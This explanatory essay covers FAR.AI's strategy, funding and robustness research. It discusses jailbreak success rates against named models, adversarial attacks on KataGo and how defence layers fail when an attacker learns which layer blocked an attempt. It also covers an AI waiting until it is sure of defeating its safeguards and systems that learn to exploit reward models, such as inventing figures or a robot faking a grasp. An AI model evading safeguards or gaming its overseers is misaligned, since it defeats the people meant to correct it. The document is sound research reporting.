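# FAR.AI's theory of change: robustness research, incubation and field-building

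## What FAR.AI is and how it expects research to reach practice

FAR.AI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. It began in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research, led by four researchers. One of them, Adam Gleave, is now its chief executive. FAR.AI does its own research, attacks commercial AI models to find their weak points, runs workshops for researchers and officials, provides a shared office for other AI safety groups, and gives out grants.

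An organisation's theory of change is its account of how its activities should produce the result it wants, which for FAR.AI is less risk from advanced AI. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them. Adversarial robustness is how well a system performs in the worst case, when someone is trying to make it fail, rather than on average. Field-building supports work on a problem indirectly, by bringing in more people, improving their skills and connecting them with each other.

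FAR.AI's technical argument is that even very capable AI systems remain exploitable, and that alignment methods can fail if they depend on such systems. Its organisational argument is that good safety ideas get stuck between a first paper and everyday use, and that somebody has to carry them through. FAR.AI has described itself in four different ways since 2022, each time identifying a somewhat different point where ideas get stuck.

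### A technical team, then an incubator

At its launch, the Fund for Alignment Research offered "a technical team as a service". It would recruit, train and manage research engineers and lend them to people who had research ideas but no staff. The founders saw that many academics and independent researchers wanted collaborators but lacked an institution or a hiring process. They also saw many talented people who wanted to enter the field but couldn't find a role that would help them get started.

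At that time, Gleave saw a few agendas with large teams, mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network). Gleave also saw many very different ideas, each pursued by only one to three people. Gleave thought some of these ideas deserved to be scaled up but would not be, because the big organisations had good reason to stick to their own agendas.

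The most similar existing organization was BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. By the fund's own comparison, BERI supplied operations, hired people mainly at a partner's request and worked mostly with whole labs, whereas the fund supplied engineers from its own team, mostly to individuals. The fund also planned to be more selective, serving the agendas it judged most promising if demand exceeded its staff's capacity. Its help was free at first, but it planned to charge heavy users at cost.

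In practice, the team worked mainly on the agendas of its own leaders, Gleave, Ethan Perez, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi, and was only trying out collaborations with two professors' labs, at Cambridge and UC Berkeley. The word "service" was therefore a slight overstatement, and the next version was less of a change than it appears.

By December 2023 FAR.AI was calling itself an "incubator and accelerator" and doing most of its research in-house. Incubation here means taking an early research idea, giving it staff, money and engineering, and scaling it up if it works. FAR.AI said in *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) that it would choose agendas that were too large for individual academics or independent researchers and not aligned with the interests of for-profit companies. Its portfolio then covered robustness, ways of learning what people value, and model evaluation. FAR.AI contrasted this range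 with AI safety labs that focused on a single direction. It had 12 full-time staff, five of them technical, and had produced 13 papers.

The rule is good for finding work that would otherwise not happen, but its second half can quickly become outdated. Protecting chatbots against misuse is now a commercial concern, and FAR.AI credits the best safeguards of 2026 to more than a year of steady investment by their developers. Five technical people are also few for three areas, and FAR.AI acknowledged this in 2023, when it regretted lacking the capacity to cultivate more agendas.

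A research portfolio works only if someone backs the promising agendas and drops the weak ones. Judging by the posts on FAR.AI's *News* page, the agenda it backed was red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Its tests of commercial models run from GPT-4 in December 2023 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 and the coding tool Qoder in September 2026. It is harder to tell which agendas FAR.AI dropped. Its clearest case of incubation is an organisation, the Safe AI Forum, which runs international dialogues between scientists. The forum began as a project under FAR.AI's legal umbrella and became an independent nonprofit in May 2025. This shows that FAR.AI can develop a new organisation until it is independent, but it is weaker evidence about research agendas, which were the portfolio's original focus.

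### The pipeline from idea to guidance

In September 2025, Gleave placed the problem at a later stage. Interviewed for *Full-Stack AI Safety*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described a long pipeline from research idea to deployment, with FAR.AI working at every stage. A small team has the idea and tries it out. The idea then needs a research field around it, which conferences can help to grow. Next comes what Gleave called definitive research, a rigorous demonstration at a scale that companies will take seriously. FAR.AI can then approach developers, and later governments, which might put the method into guidance or regulation. Governments matter most when a method benefits the whole field but no single company gains by adopting it.

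Gleave's example was FAR.AI's research on using lie detectors to train models not to deceive. If the method still worked on large open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download and modify), FAR.AI would release the improved versions so that developers had no reason to prefer the originals. It would then ask regulators to require a technique at least as good, without specifying which one. By June 2026 FAR.AI had published results for Llama and Qwen models of different sizes, so the project had reached the demonstration stage.

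Most AI safety nonprofits pick one niche along this route. Gleave granted that this keeps them focused, but complained that often "the baton just gets dropped" because nobody is there to take over a finished piece of work.

One of Gleave's own examples slightly weakens the case for having one organisation own every stage. AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if those systems try to subvert their users, came from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and FAR.AI helped it grow by co-hosting conferences. The handover succeeded, though it needed a second organisation willing to take up the work.

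FAR.AI now describes itself as an "AI security research and adoption" nonprofit and has made the pipeline its formal operating model. It starts with foundational research done in-house, then builds the field through events and grants that draw other researchers to the initial ideas. In the applied research stage, it takes the best ideas from that wider field and builds prototypes at close to the scale of the leading models. Under adoption, FAR.AI lists testing models before release, consulting for their developers, building technical capacity in governments and bringing decision-makers together. In the last stage, incentives, it advises governments and publishes evaluations that rank models by safety.

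Gleave's 2025 account had no separate stage for incentives and put more weight on methods good enough that everyone would want them. Gleave's experience of reporting flaws to developers helps explain why that stage was added. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave described telling one company about a serious hole in its safeguards and hearing that a fix was not on its roadmap. Another company treated the same kind of result as its most urgent class of problem. If that is typical, developers who already care will act on good evidence, and the others need outside pressure.

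### Adoption in practice: the European contract

The most concrete case of adoption so far is a contract with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models under the EU's AI Act. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI announced that it would spend three years helping the office assess whether AI models make it easier to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its partners are SaferAI, which works on risk modelling, and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. SecureBio (2026) confirmed that FAR.AI leads the group.

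The consortium and the AI Office first hold workshops to set out how an attack might unfold, where AI could help an attacker and what level of help should cause alarm. The consortium then uses these scenarios to develop tests, a standard procedure for running them and a template for reporting results. It also attacks models to find out how much help a determined person could extract, and regularly briefs the Commission on new models and incidents. FAR.AI has a smaller role in a separate part of the programme, where it red-teams models for harmful manipulation.

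The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice links the work to the Commission's enforcement powers to monitor whether developers comply, evaluate their models, and make them reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The Commission will keep some of the tests private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass them.

The contract is only a partial test of the theory of change, though. In Gleave's pipeline, a research idea matures until companies use it and governments point to it as good practice. Here, a government is buying FAR.AI's skill at finding weaknesses. FAR.AI won real influence through a public tender, drawing on expertise from its earlier research, but the contract is not yet an example of a safety method going from research idea to company use and government endorsement.

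The funding is also modest. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) put the tender's six parts at 9 million euros in total. An even split would leave 1.5 million euros for this part, shared among six organisations over three years.

Evidence of adoption by companies is more limited. FAR.AI writes in *AI Security & Red-Teaming* that its testing before and after release has helped various developers improve their safeguards. That claim would be easier to assess if FAR.AI named a developer and the change it made.

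### Money, size and targets

In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI reported more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. It named five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team, and train at least 20 fellows annually. FAR.AI said the mix of funders made it more resilient and independent, but did not say how much each had committed.

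Coefficient Giving's records show some of the grants to FAR.AI. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* covers the first general grant, and its *FAR AI — AI Field Building* covers a later one for events and outreach. Related entries on the same pages list four more grants. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists another for communications.

| Purpose | Amount | Date |
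|---|---|---|
| General support | $625,000 | December 2022 |
| Alignment workshop before the NeurIPS conference | $166,500 | 2023 |
| Projects by independent researchers, mentored by Ethan Perez | $645,750 | January 2024 |
| Further projects mentored by Perez | $2,400,000 | 2024 |
| FAR.Labs, the shared office, over three years | $1,700,000 | 2024 |
| Events and outreach, over two years | $1,800,000 | April 2024 |
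| Communications, over two years | $2,420,253 | undated |

These come to about $9.8 million. FAR.AI also states in *Grantmaking* that Open Philanthropy funds its grant programme with $12 million. The grant programme and the Perez projects support other researchers, so not all of this money pays for FAR.AI's own work.

FAR.AI's largest awards were $6.7 million for field-building in April 2025 and $29 million for research and field-building that September, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference that tracks grants. The list does not give the funder beside each grant, but the gr titles follow Open Philanthropy's usual form, and earlier entries match its own pages in title and amount. Coefficient Giving is therefore the likely source of both, which would bring its 2025 commitments to about $35.7 million. That is nearly forty times the amount from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which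 FAR.AI lists beside it and which gave $200,000 plus $719,000 in matching money for the same year.

FAR.AI has several funders but probably depends heavily on one, Coefficient Giving. It was more open about this in *From Discovery to Deployment*, its newsletter from around the time of the funding announcement, where it said it was still "actively seeking to diversify" and asked readers for introductions to funders outside the usual AI safety circle. A change in Coefficient Giving's priorities could affect the research team, the events, the office and the grant programme all at once.

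A funder that gives larger grants over time presumably approves of the earlier work. Outsiders cannot check why, because the grant pages list a purpose and an amount but no assessment of results. The Commission's choice of FAR.AI in a public tender is some outside endorsement of its capacity to test models, but not of its whole strategy.

FAR.AI's targets for 2028 will not make assessment much easier. It aims to make three to five major technical breakthroughs, influence the safety standards that leading developers adopt, and help inform key decision-makers. Only the first target has a number, and FAR.AI has not defined what would count as a breakthrough. Its announcement compares its research directions with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots usable. Three to five results of that importance by 2028 would be extraordinary for a group of any size, but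 a looser definition could make the target easy to meet.

### Breadth, and the trouble with judging one's hosts

FAR.AI risks doing none of its work well by trying to do everything. Gleave accepts that specialists are more focused, but replies that startups also have to handle research, engineering and sales together. The comparison is limited because a startup usually does all these things for one product, and its customers soon complain if the product is bad. FAR.AI does them for several lines of work, and most of its money comes from donors, who see less of the work and are slower to notice problems.

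Still, the breadth is probably less of a drawback than a list of activities suggests. The people who break safeguards for developers use much the same skills for the European contract and for public rankings, and each job informs the others. This argument works well for red-teaming, but less well for a workshop for journalists or research into how a neural network plans its moves in a puzzle game. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that he would welcome more competitors so that FAR.AI could do fewer things.

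The conflict between FAR.AI's roles is more serious. According to Gleave's AI Frontiers biography (*Adam Gleave*), FAR.AI tests models before release for developers including OpenAI, and after release for governments including the EU AI Office. Gleave also sits on the AI Act's Scientific Panel, which advises that office. FAR.AI invites the same developers to its workshops, and since July 2026 it has publicly ranked them using what it calls an independent benchmark of their safeguards (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

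In 2025 a podcast host asked Gleave whether FAR.AI might become a private regulator. Gleave answered that FAR.AI was on good terms with both companies and governments because it had no hard power over either, and that an oversight role would reduce its ability to bring people together. He thought the role might still be worth taking on, and said FAR.AI could move either the oversight work or the events into a separate organisation.

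A ranking is weaker than regulation because FAR.AI cannot compel anyone to act. But a ranking can embarrass a company, and a company that expects this has less reason to share early models or speak freely at a workshop. The opposite risk is that FAR.AI goes easy on companies whose cooperation it needs. Funding adds to this risk, because the AI Safety Fund is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

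FAR.AI's first ranking shows no obvious favouritism. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI did best, but Google's was one of the two that took little effort to break, and FAR.AI published its method along with the results. One ranking is not enough to tell how FAR.AI would treat a company that threatened to withdraw access.

There is also a case for accepting the conflict, because convening alone has not always been enough. At a FAR.AI workshop, someone proposed that developers notify one another before training models that reason in a form people cannot read. Even that met resistance from companies worried about leaking trade secrets, and Gleave concluded that a third party would probably have to step in.

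FAR.AI has so far run both its events and its rankings itself. Developers were still accepting at least some invitations in September 2026, when it brought several together with UN officials and counterterrorism experts in New York. Attendance by Google and xAI, whose models did worst in the ranking, would better show how much the ranking has affected developers' willingness to take part.

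## The claim that highly capable AI systems stay exploitable

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay on FAR.AI's website, Gleave argued that AI systems may remain easy to fool even when they are better than any human at their task, because their worst-case performance may keep lagging behind their average performance. As far as he knew, no machine learning system doing anything non-trivial had ever withstood an adversarial attack (an input or strategy chosen to make it fail) by a well-resourced attacker. Ordinary software also has flaws, but major operating systems had become hard to break into over the years, while AI systems often took very little effort to break.

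Much of the evidence at the time came from image recognition. Researchers had known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Nearly a decade later, DensePure, one of the best defences, could guarantee the right answer on only about 55% of images if an attacker made changes too small for people to see. It also came with a robustness tax, the ordinary performance that a system gives up to become harder to attack. DensePure scored 84% on unaltered images, a level undefended models had reached four years earlier, while the best undefended model scored 91%. If this tax persists, the most capable system at any given time may also be one of the easiest to exploit, because its developer chose performance over robustness.

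Gleave counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This standard is low enough that an attacker could still trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade, or even divert most of its resources for a while, provided the damage wasn't permanent and the tricks eventually ran out. The essay gave a 20% chance that researchers would meet the standard before transformative AI (roughly, AI that reshapes the world economy), a 45% chance that they would meet it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would.

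"Afterwards" got the best odds because transformative AI would change the incentives. Much of the economy would depend on vulnerable systems, so defence would attract far more money, and AI could do some of the research. Attackers would also have better tools, but Gleave thought defenders might eventually find methods that last, as cryptographers did. For decades codebreakers kept up with codemakers. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, was still believed secure when Gleave wrote. In the pessimistic case, attack and defence keep improving together. Human-level intelligence does not protect against manipulation, since cults have persuaded people to give up their possessions and sometimes their lives.

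### Why Go was a hard test

The Go program KataGo is a better test of whether highly capable systems stay exploitable than image classifiers or early chatbots, whose failures could be explained by limited ability. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far better than any person. Because Go is a contest between two opponents, its training is aimed at resisting an adversary, and an attacker can only make legal moves. KataGo also searches ahead before each move, which ought to catch some of its neural network's mistakes.

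Tony Wang and colleagues, including researchers from FAR.AI, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The program could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, and it practised against a frozen copy of KataGo. It won 97% of games against a superhuman version, and its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

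The adversarial program beat KataGo without playing good Go. In the "cyclic attack", KataGo ends up with a ring of stones around a small enemy group, misjudges how safe the ring is, and loses the whole ring. Amateur players can easily learn to see this coming.

More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not stop the cyclic attack. An earlier attack had won 99% of games against KataGo with no search, but failed once KataGo examined 32 positions per move. The cyclic attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, although about 2,000 is enough for strongly superhuman play.

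Without further training, the attacking program won only about 3% of games against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. But a Go expert on the team learned its strategy, adapted it over a few games and then frequently beat Leela Zero without a computer's help. These wins show more clearly than the 3% win rate that separately built programs shared the same weakness. DeepMind researchers also exploited their own replica of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo largely follows.

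### Three defences for KataGo

One objection is that nobody had tried to make KataGo robust. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of doing so.

KataGo's developer had already started the simplest defence, which was to begin a small share of training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained that attacker further against the improved KataGo, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and its win rate went back up to 92%. Another attacker beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also found an unrelated "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then forbids the expected recapture. This attack won 91%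 of games against a December 2023 version that used less search.

For the next defence, the researchers repeatedly trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, over nine rounds. Given a reasonable amount of search, the final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But the attacker from the last round, which KataGo had not yet trained against, could win 90% of games, falling to 42% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, using under 5% of the defender's computing power.

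Finally, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a vision transformer. The new program was the first of its kind to play at a professional level. Cyclic attacks still beat it, which ruled out the convolutional design as the cause. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that trains only against itself may never encounter the unusual positions that would correct its mistake.

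The defences made new attacks need more training, and several of these attacks weakened as KataGo searched more. But KataGo had to learn each variant of the ring separately, even though they all look much the same to a person. This is a problem for any defence that works by collecting known attacks and training against them.

The Go attackers had a big advantage over people attacking a commercial chatbot, though, because they could practise for as long as they liked against a system that never changed, with no risk of being banned or refused a game.

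### Whether size helps language models

Nikolaus Howe and colleagues at FAR.AI looked for the same pattern in language models, first in a 2024 blog post, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, and then in a longer paper, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025). They tested two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from about 10 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam.

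Without special training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. When the researchers trained models on examples of attacks, the larger ones needed fewer examples. But each example took more computing power to process, so larger models gained less robustness from the same amount of computing power. Attackers succeeded more often as they used more computing power. In every model studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did, although the trends did not rule out defenders gaining the advantage with much larger models.

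These results and the Go experiments supported Gleave's 2023 position well, but they are now dated. The language models were small by today's standards, and the study tested only defences trained into the model itself. Developers have since added separate systems that monitor the model's inputs, reasoning and outputs.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI's 2025 tests still found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, including safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Gleave mostly blamed careless implementation rather than flaws in the methods, and compared this with cryptography, where strong algorithms leak secrets when people implement them badly.

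The results of July 2026 were more mixed. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran the same 1,500 jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) against four leading models. They assembled 1,000 at random from a common pool of components and chose the other 500 with an expert's guidance. The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. An answer counted as a success only if it was on topic and contained enough of the harmful content.

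| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert-guided attacks were universal against Grok, and nearly half were against Gemini. All four models were flagships, so general capability poorly explains a gap this wide. The history of each developer's models supports this. The previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack. Grok 4.5 fixed the biology vulnerabilities that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but did no better or did worse in the other four areas. Gleave attributes this to all the developers having started with biology, which gave them the most time to improve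 their safeguards there. The 2023 essay was therefore right that greater capability doesn't automatically bring robustness, but too pessimistic about what sustained effort could achieve.

If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. FAR.AI's components allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of that would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks. More importantly, the test left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees how an attempt failed, changes it and tries again. The Go attackers worked this way, and KataGo also did well against attacks that had stopped adapting. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges this limitation, calling the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

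FAR.AI had apparently not published a newer edition by early December 2026, though Gleave has promised one that includes open-weight models. Other groups have tested newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. One success is much less useful than a universal jailbreak, so these figures don't contradict FAR.AI's zeros, but they show that even the best safeguards can still fail. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), another public measure, was released on 1 December and includes a test of whether models still refuse under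 common attacks.

### Gleave's change of mind

That July, Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that he had spent much of his career arguing that this field was offence-dominant, meaning that attackers keep the advantage when both sides try hard. He had worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and doubted that anyone would solve it. But he now thought that stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns looked "defense dominant with the right technologies".

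One of his reasons is that the attacker's task is different. To fool an image classifier, an attacker has to flip a single decision. To get real help with a weapon, the attacker needs a model to understand a harmful project and assist with it for thousands of words without being caught by monitoring of its reasoning or its answers. Developers can also refuse anything close to the dangerous area if they accept annoying some customers. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, it treated this as a biology question and switched him to a weaker model. This is a new form of the robustness tax, in which the model is as capable as before but answers fewer questions.

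Developers can also quickly update the separate filters around a large model, whereas retraining the model itself is slow and expensive. A jailbreak is therefore becoming more like an unknown software flaw. An attacker can use it quietly for a while but will lose it by using it too widely.

Gleave said that a persistent, well-resourced expert can still find a universal jailbreak in the best models, and that this takes FAR.AI's own team on the order of weeks. He doubted that current safeguards would stop a nation state or a rich criminal gang.

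Dual-use requests, which can serve good or bad ends, are even harder to handle. A developer can easily refuse questions about sake, but not ordinary programming work, which often looks like hacking and brings in much of the revenue. Refusing can also hurt defenders. When an OpenAI test agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, investigators had to use an open-weight model because the closed ones wouldn't help analyse the attack. If developers allow such requests, some abuse will follow, and Gleave thinks safeguards will then mainly delay attackers while hospitals and others work to fix their systems faster.

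Open-weight models are the easiest to exploit. FAR.AI tests every leading release and has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one. Users can also modify these models to remove their refusals, and *Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, reports that models altered this way have almost no guardrails. For the near future, Gleave prefers to keep the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that users can extract less of it from the models.

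These exceptions make the new position narrower than it first sounds. The 2023 bar was that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A few weeks of expert work is practical for a government, and a few hours is practical for almost anyone. Gleave has changed his mind about where the trend is going for closed, well-defended models, which is a real concession from someone who had bet against it. But the problem is still unsolved by his own definition.

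### Whether the layers fail together

Much of Gleave's optimism depends on defence in depth, which means using several different safeguards so that an attacker must get through all of them. In his 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he described an ideal case in which three layers each let through 1% of attacks and fail independently, so only one attack in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) gets through all three.

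Layered defenses only work if the attacker can't tell which layer blocked an attempt. Gleave compared them to a PIN. A 12-digit PIN has a trillion possibilities, but someone who learns which digit is wrong can test the digits one at a time and needs at most 120 guesses.

Real layers are also far from independent. Developers often build the filters from the same model they are protecting, or from a smaller relative, and attacks that work on one model often work on others. If the first layer fails 1% of the time, and each of the other two has a 50% chance of failing when it does, the combined failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400. That is 2,500 times the rate for independent layers. The 1% figure is also optimistic, since Gleave guessed in 2026 that a single well-made layer might catch 80% of attacks or more. Three layers that each catch 80% would let through one attack in 125 even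 if they were fully independent. He now recommends a few strong and different defences over many weak ones, and warns that some popular monitors make the problem worse because they rely on the protected model's own internal signals.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has a more basic objection, which the podcast's host put to Gleave in 2025. Mowshowitz expects all the layers to fail at once and for the same reason, because a sufficiently clever AI will do something nobody planned for, and will wait until it is confident of winning. On this view, defence in depth can at best delay failure a little.

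Gleave agreed that current layers are highly correlated, but disagreed that the failure would come without warning. Developers could train a model to attack its own safeguards and see how far it gets. This would show whether such an attack was possible, even if they couldn't tell whether their normal models were planning one. He was fairly confident about an AI with a single session, no lasting memory and one chance to succeed, but much less confident about thousands of agents running freely inside a company with only an output filter. The leaderboard can't settle this disagreement because it tested fixed attacks designed by people, while Mowshowitz is worried about attacks designed by the AI itself.

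## Why exploitable systems would undermine alignment

An AI system that outsiders can trick is a problem for anyone who relies on it. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave was more worried about a main system tricking the helper systems that developers use to align it. The main system is the AI that acts in the world, for instance by talking to users, and the helpers are models that train or check it. Gleave thought a well-aligned main system might cope with being exploitable, especially if it could repair its own flaws. But if the main system exploits its helpers during training, it may never become aligned.

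The argument has five steps:

1. Most alignment methods use helper systems to train or check the main system.
2. Helpers are machine learning models too, so they are probably exploitable.
3. When a helper's score is the training signal, training strengthens whatever behaviour the helper scores highly.
4. Some behaviour scores highly because the helper is mistaken about it, and training strengthens that behaviour as well.
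5. The main system may therefore learn to exploit the helper instead of doing what people want.

The training process can find the helper's mistakes by trial and error, so step 4 does not require a clever or scheming AI. In the Go experiments, an attacker that began with random play needed as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time to beat an undefended version, and 6% to beat a hardened one.

### An example with a reward model

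Suppose a company wants a chatbot to summarise medical research accurately. People compare pairs of summaries, and the company trains a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer. The reward model then scores far more summaries than people could read, and the company trains the chatbot to get high scores.

People may have preferred summaries with exact figures because those summaries were usually more accurate. The reward model could learn to reward exact figures whether or not they are true, and score a summary with invented figures two points higher than an honest one. Whenever the chatbot invents a figure, training makes it slightly more likely to do so again, so the scores go up while the summaries get worse.

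Real reward models have made cruder mistakes than this, such as giving high scores to gibberish. More human judgement does not always help. In one case, a simulated robot fooled the people judging it by learning to look as if it was grasping an object.

### Which methods are most at risk

Gleave rated five groups of alignment methods by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. Ability depends on the computing power available for finding an exploit and on how much the main system can learn about the helper. Incentive is strongest when the main system is trained to improve the helper's output. The ratings are Gleave's own judgements.

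| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward models | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Imitation | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Learned reward models carry a high risk because the whole aim of training is to get a high score from them. Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work too complex for them to judge alone, for example by having two AIs debate in front of a judge. It also carries a high risk because the main system is still trained to satisfy its overseer. The AI assistance may stop the main system from fooling a person, but not if the same trick fools both the person and the assistant.

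Imitation trains a model to copy examples of human behaviour. The model can only improve by copying more closely, so the nearest thing to cheating is memorising the examples too exactly, which is fairly harmless. But a model trained this way does not get much better than the people it copies.

Amplification is meant to get past that limit. A model trained by imitation splits a hard question into parts and gives them to copies of itself, and developers train a new model on the combined answers. The model is well placed to exploit its copies, since it shares their weaknesses, but its incentive is to avoid questions that would confuse them, because it relies on their answers. The remaining danger is that one bad answer causes errors throughout the chain of questions.

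Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests and interpretability methods, check a model without training it. The model usually doesn't have the exact tests in advance and can't practise against them. Some of these tools also examine the model's weights, which it can't easily control. But if an expensive model fails one test, its developer will probably adjust the training and try again rather than discard it. Each retry gives the model another chance to pass for the wrong reasons. A model with information about the tests and long-term aims of its own would also have an incentive to pass them.

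The table's ranking is plausible, but developers can't just choose the safer methods. Imitation can only bring a model to roughly human ability, and auditing can reveal that a model is badly aligned but doesn't fix it. To train a model beyond human ability, developers will probably need a helper that gives feedback, and Gleave rated the methods that use one as the riskiest.

### Designing for helpers that fail

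Developers could try to make the helpers robust, or they could use fault-tolerant alignment methods, which still work when the main system can exploit some of the helpers. Gleave clearly preferred fault tolerance. Many researchers had already spent a decade on robustness with modest results, while few had worked on fault tolerance. In the essay's comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, he called robustness largely intractable and worth improving only at the margin.

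He likened the two approaches to practices in computer security, where engineers fix flaws in programs but also limit what each program can do, so that one flaw causes less damage. Some central part still has to be trustworthy, but it can be much smaller than the whole system. The essay made four main suggestions for applying this to alignment.

If training doesn't need a helper system, developers should prevent the main system from querying it and keep its results out of training. This suits auditing tools, but a reward model can't be fully isolated because training depends on its scores.

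If several helpers work in different ways, one may still raise the alarm after the main system has fooled the others. Adding more similar models is not enough, because they tend to fail together, as similar safeguards do. Every alignment technique can also fail under some conditions, so Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether different techniques fail independently or together.

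**Limiting optimisation.** Developers can penalise the main system for moving too far from the model it started as. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence, which compares how likely the two models are to give each answer. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose the medical chatbot originally invents figures in one out of 1,000 summaries, and the reward model scores those summaries two points higher than all others. Training raises the share of summaries with invented figures to about 0.7% with β = 1 and about 96% with β = 0.2. The reward model has the same flaw in both cases, but a weaker penalty lets training exploit it much more. Developers can also generate several answers from the original model and keep the one with the highest score, though this takes a lot of computation when they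 need many answers.

Once people have corrected the helper, developers can return the main system to a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) from before it learned the exploit, and retrain it with the better helper. The helper then only has to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly. If the retrained system behaves very differently from the previous one, that is a sign that the previous one had found an exploit. Gleave expected this approach to need much more data than ordinary training, and suggested measuring how much more to estimate how serious the robustness problem is.

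The essay proposed these measures but did not test them. Limiting optimisation was already common practice. The other three were newer, and it was less certain that developers would accept their drawbacks.

### Whether frequent feedback solves the problem

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made the main objection in the LessWrong comments. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people keep judging new answers during training. If the chatbot starts inventing figures, some of the summaries containing them will reach the human judges, who will mark them down, and the reward model will learn from the correction. The reward model therefore only has to judge the main system's current behavior accurately, not withstand every possible attack.

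On this view, the main drawback of a weak reward model is that training requires more human feedback. Larger models generally need fewer examples, so the extra feedback required should shrink over time. Greenblatt also thought that hacking a reward model was mostly harmless, because it gives the developer a worse product and a commercial reason to fix it early. He thought the same reasoning applied to debate and other kinds of AI-assisted oversight. The argument depends on the main system being unable to fool the human judges.

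Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary human feedback. He agreed that, in the worst case, the main system would probably just move from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but not very dangerous. He later said the discussion had moved him towards Greenblatt's framing of the problem.

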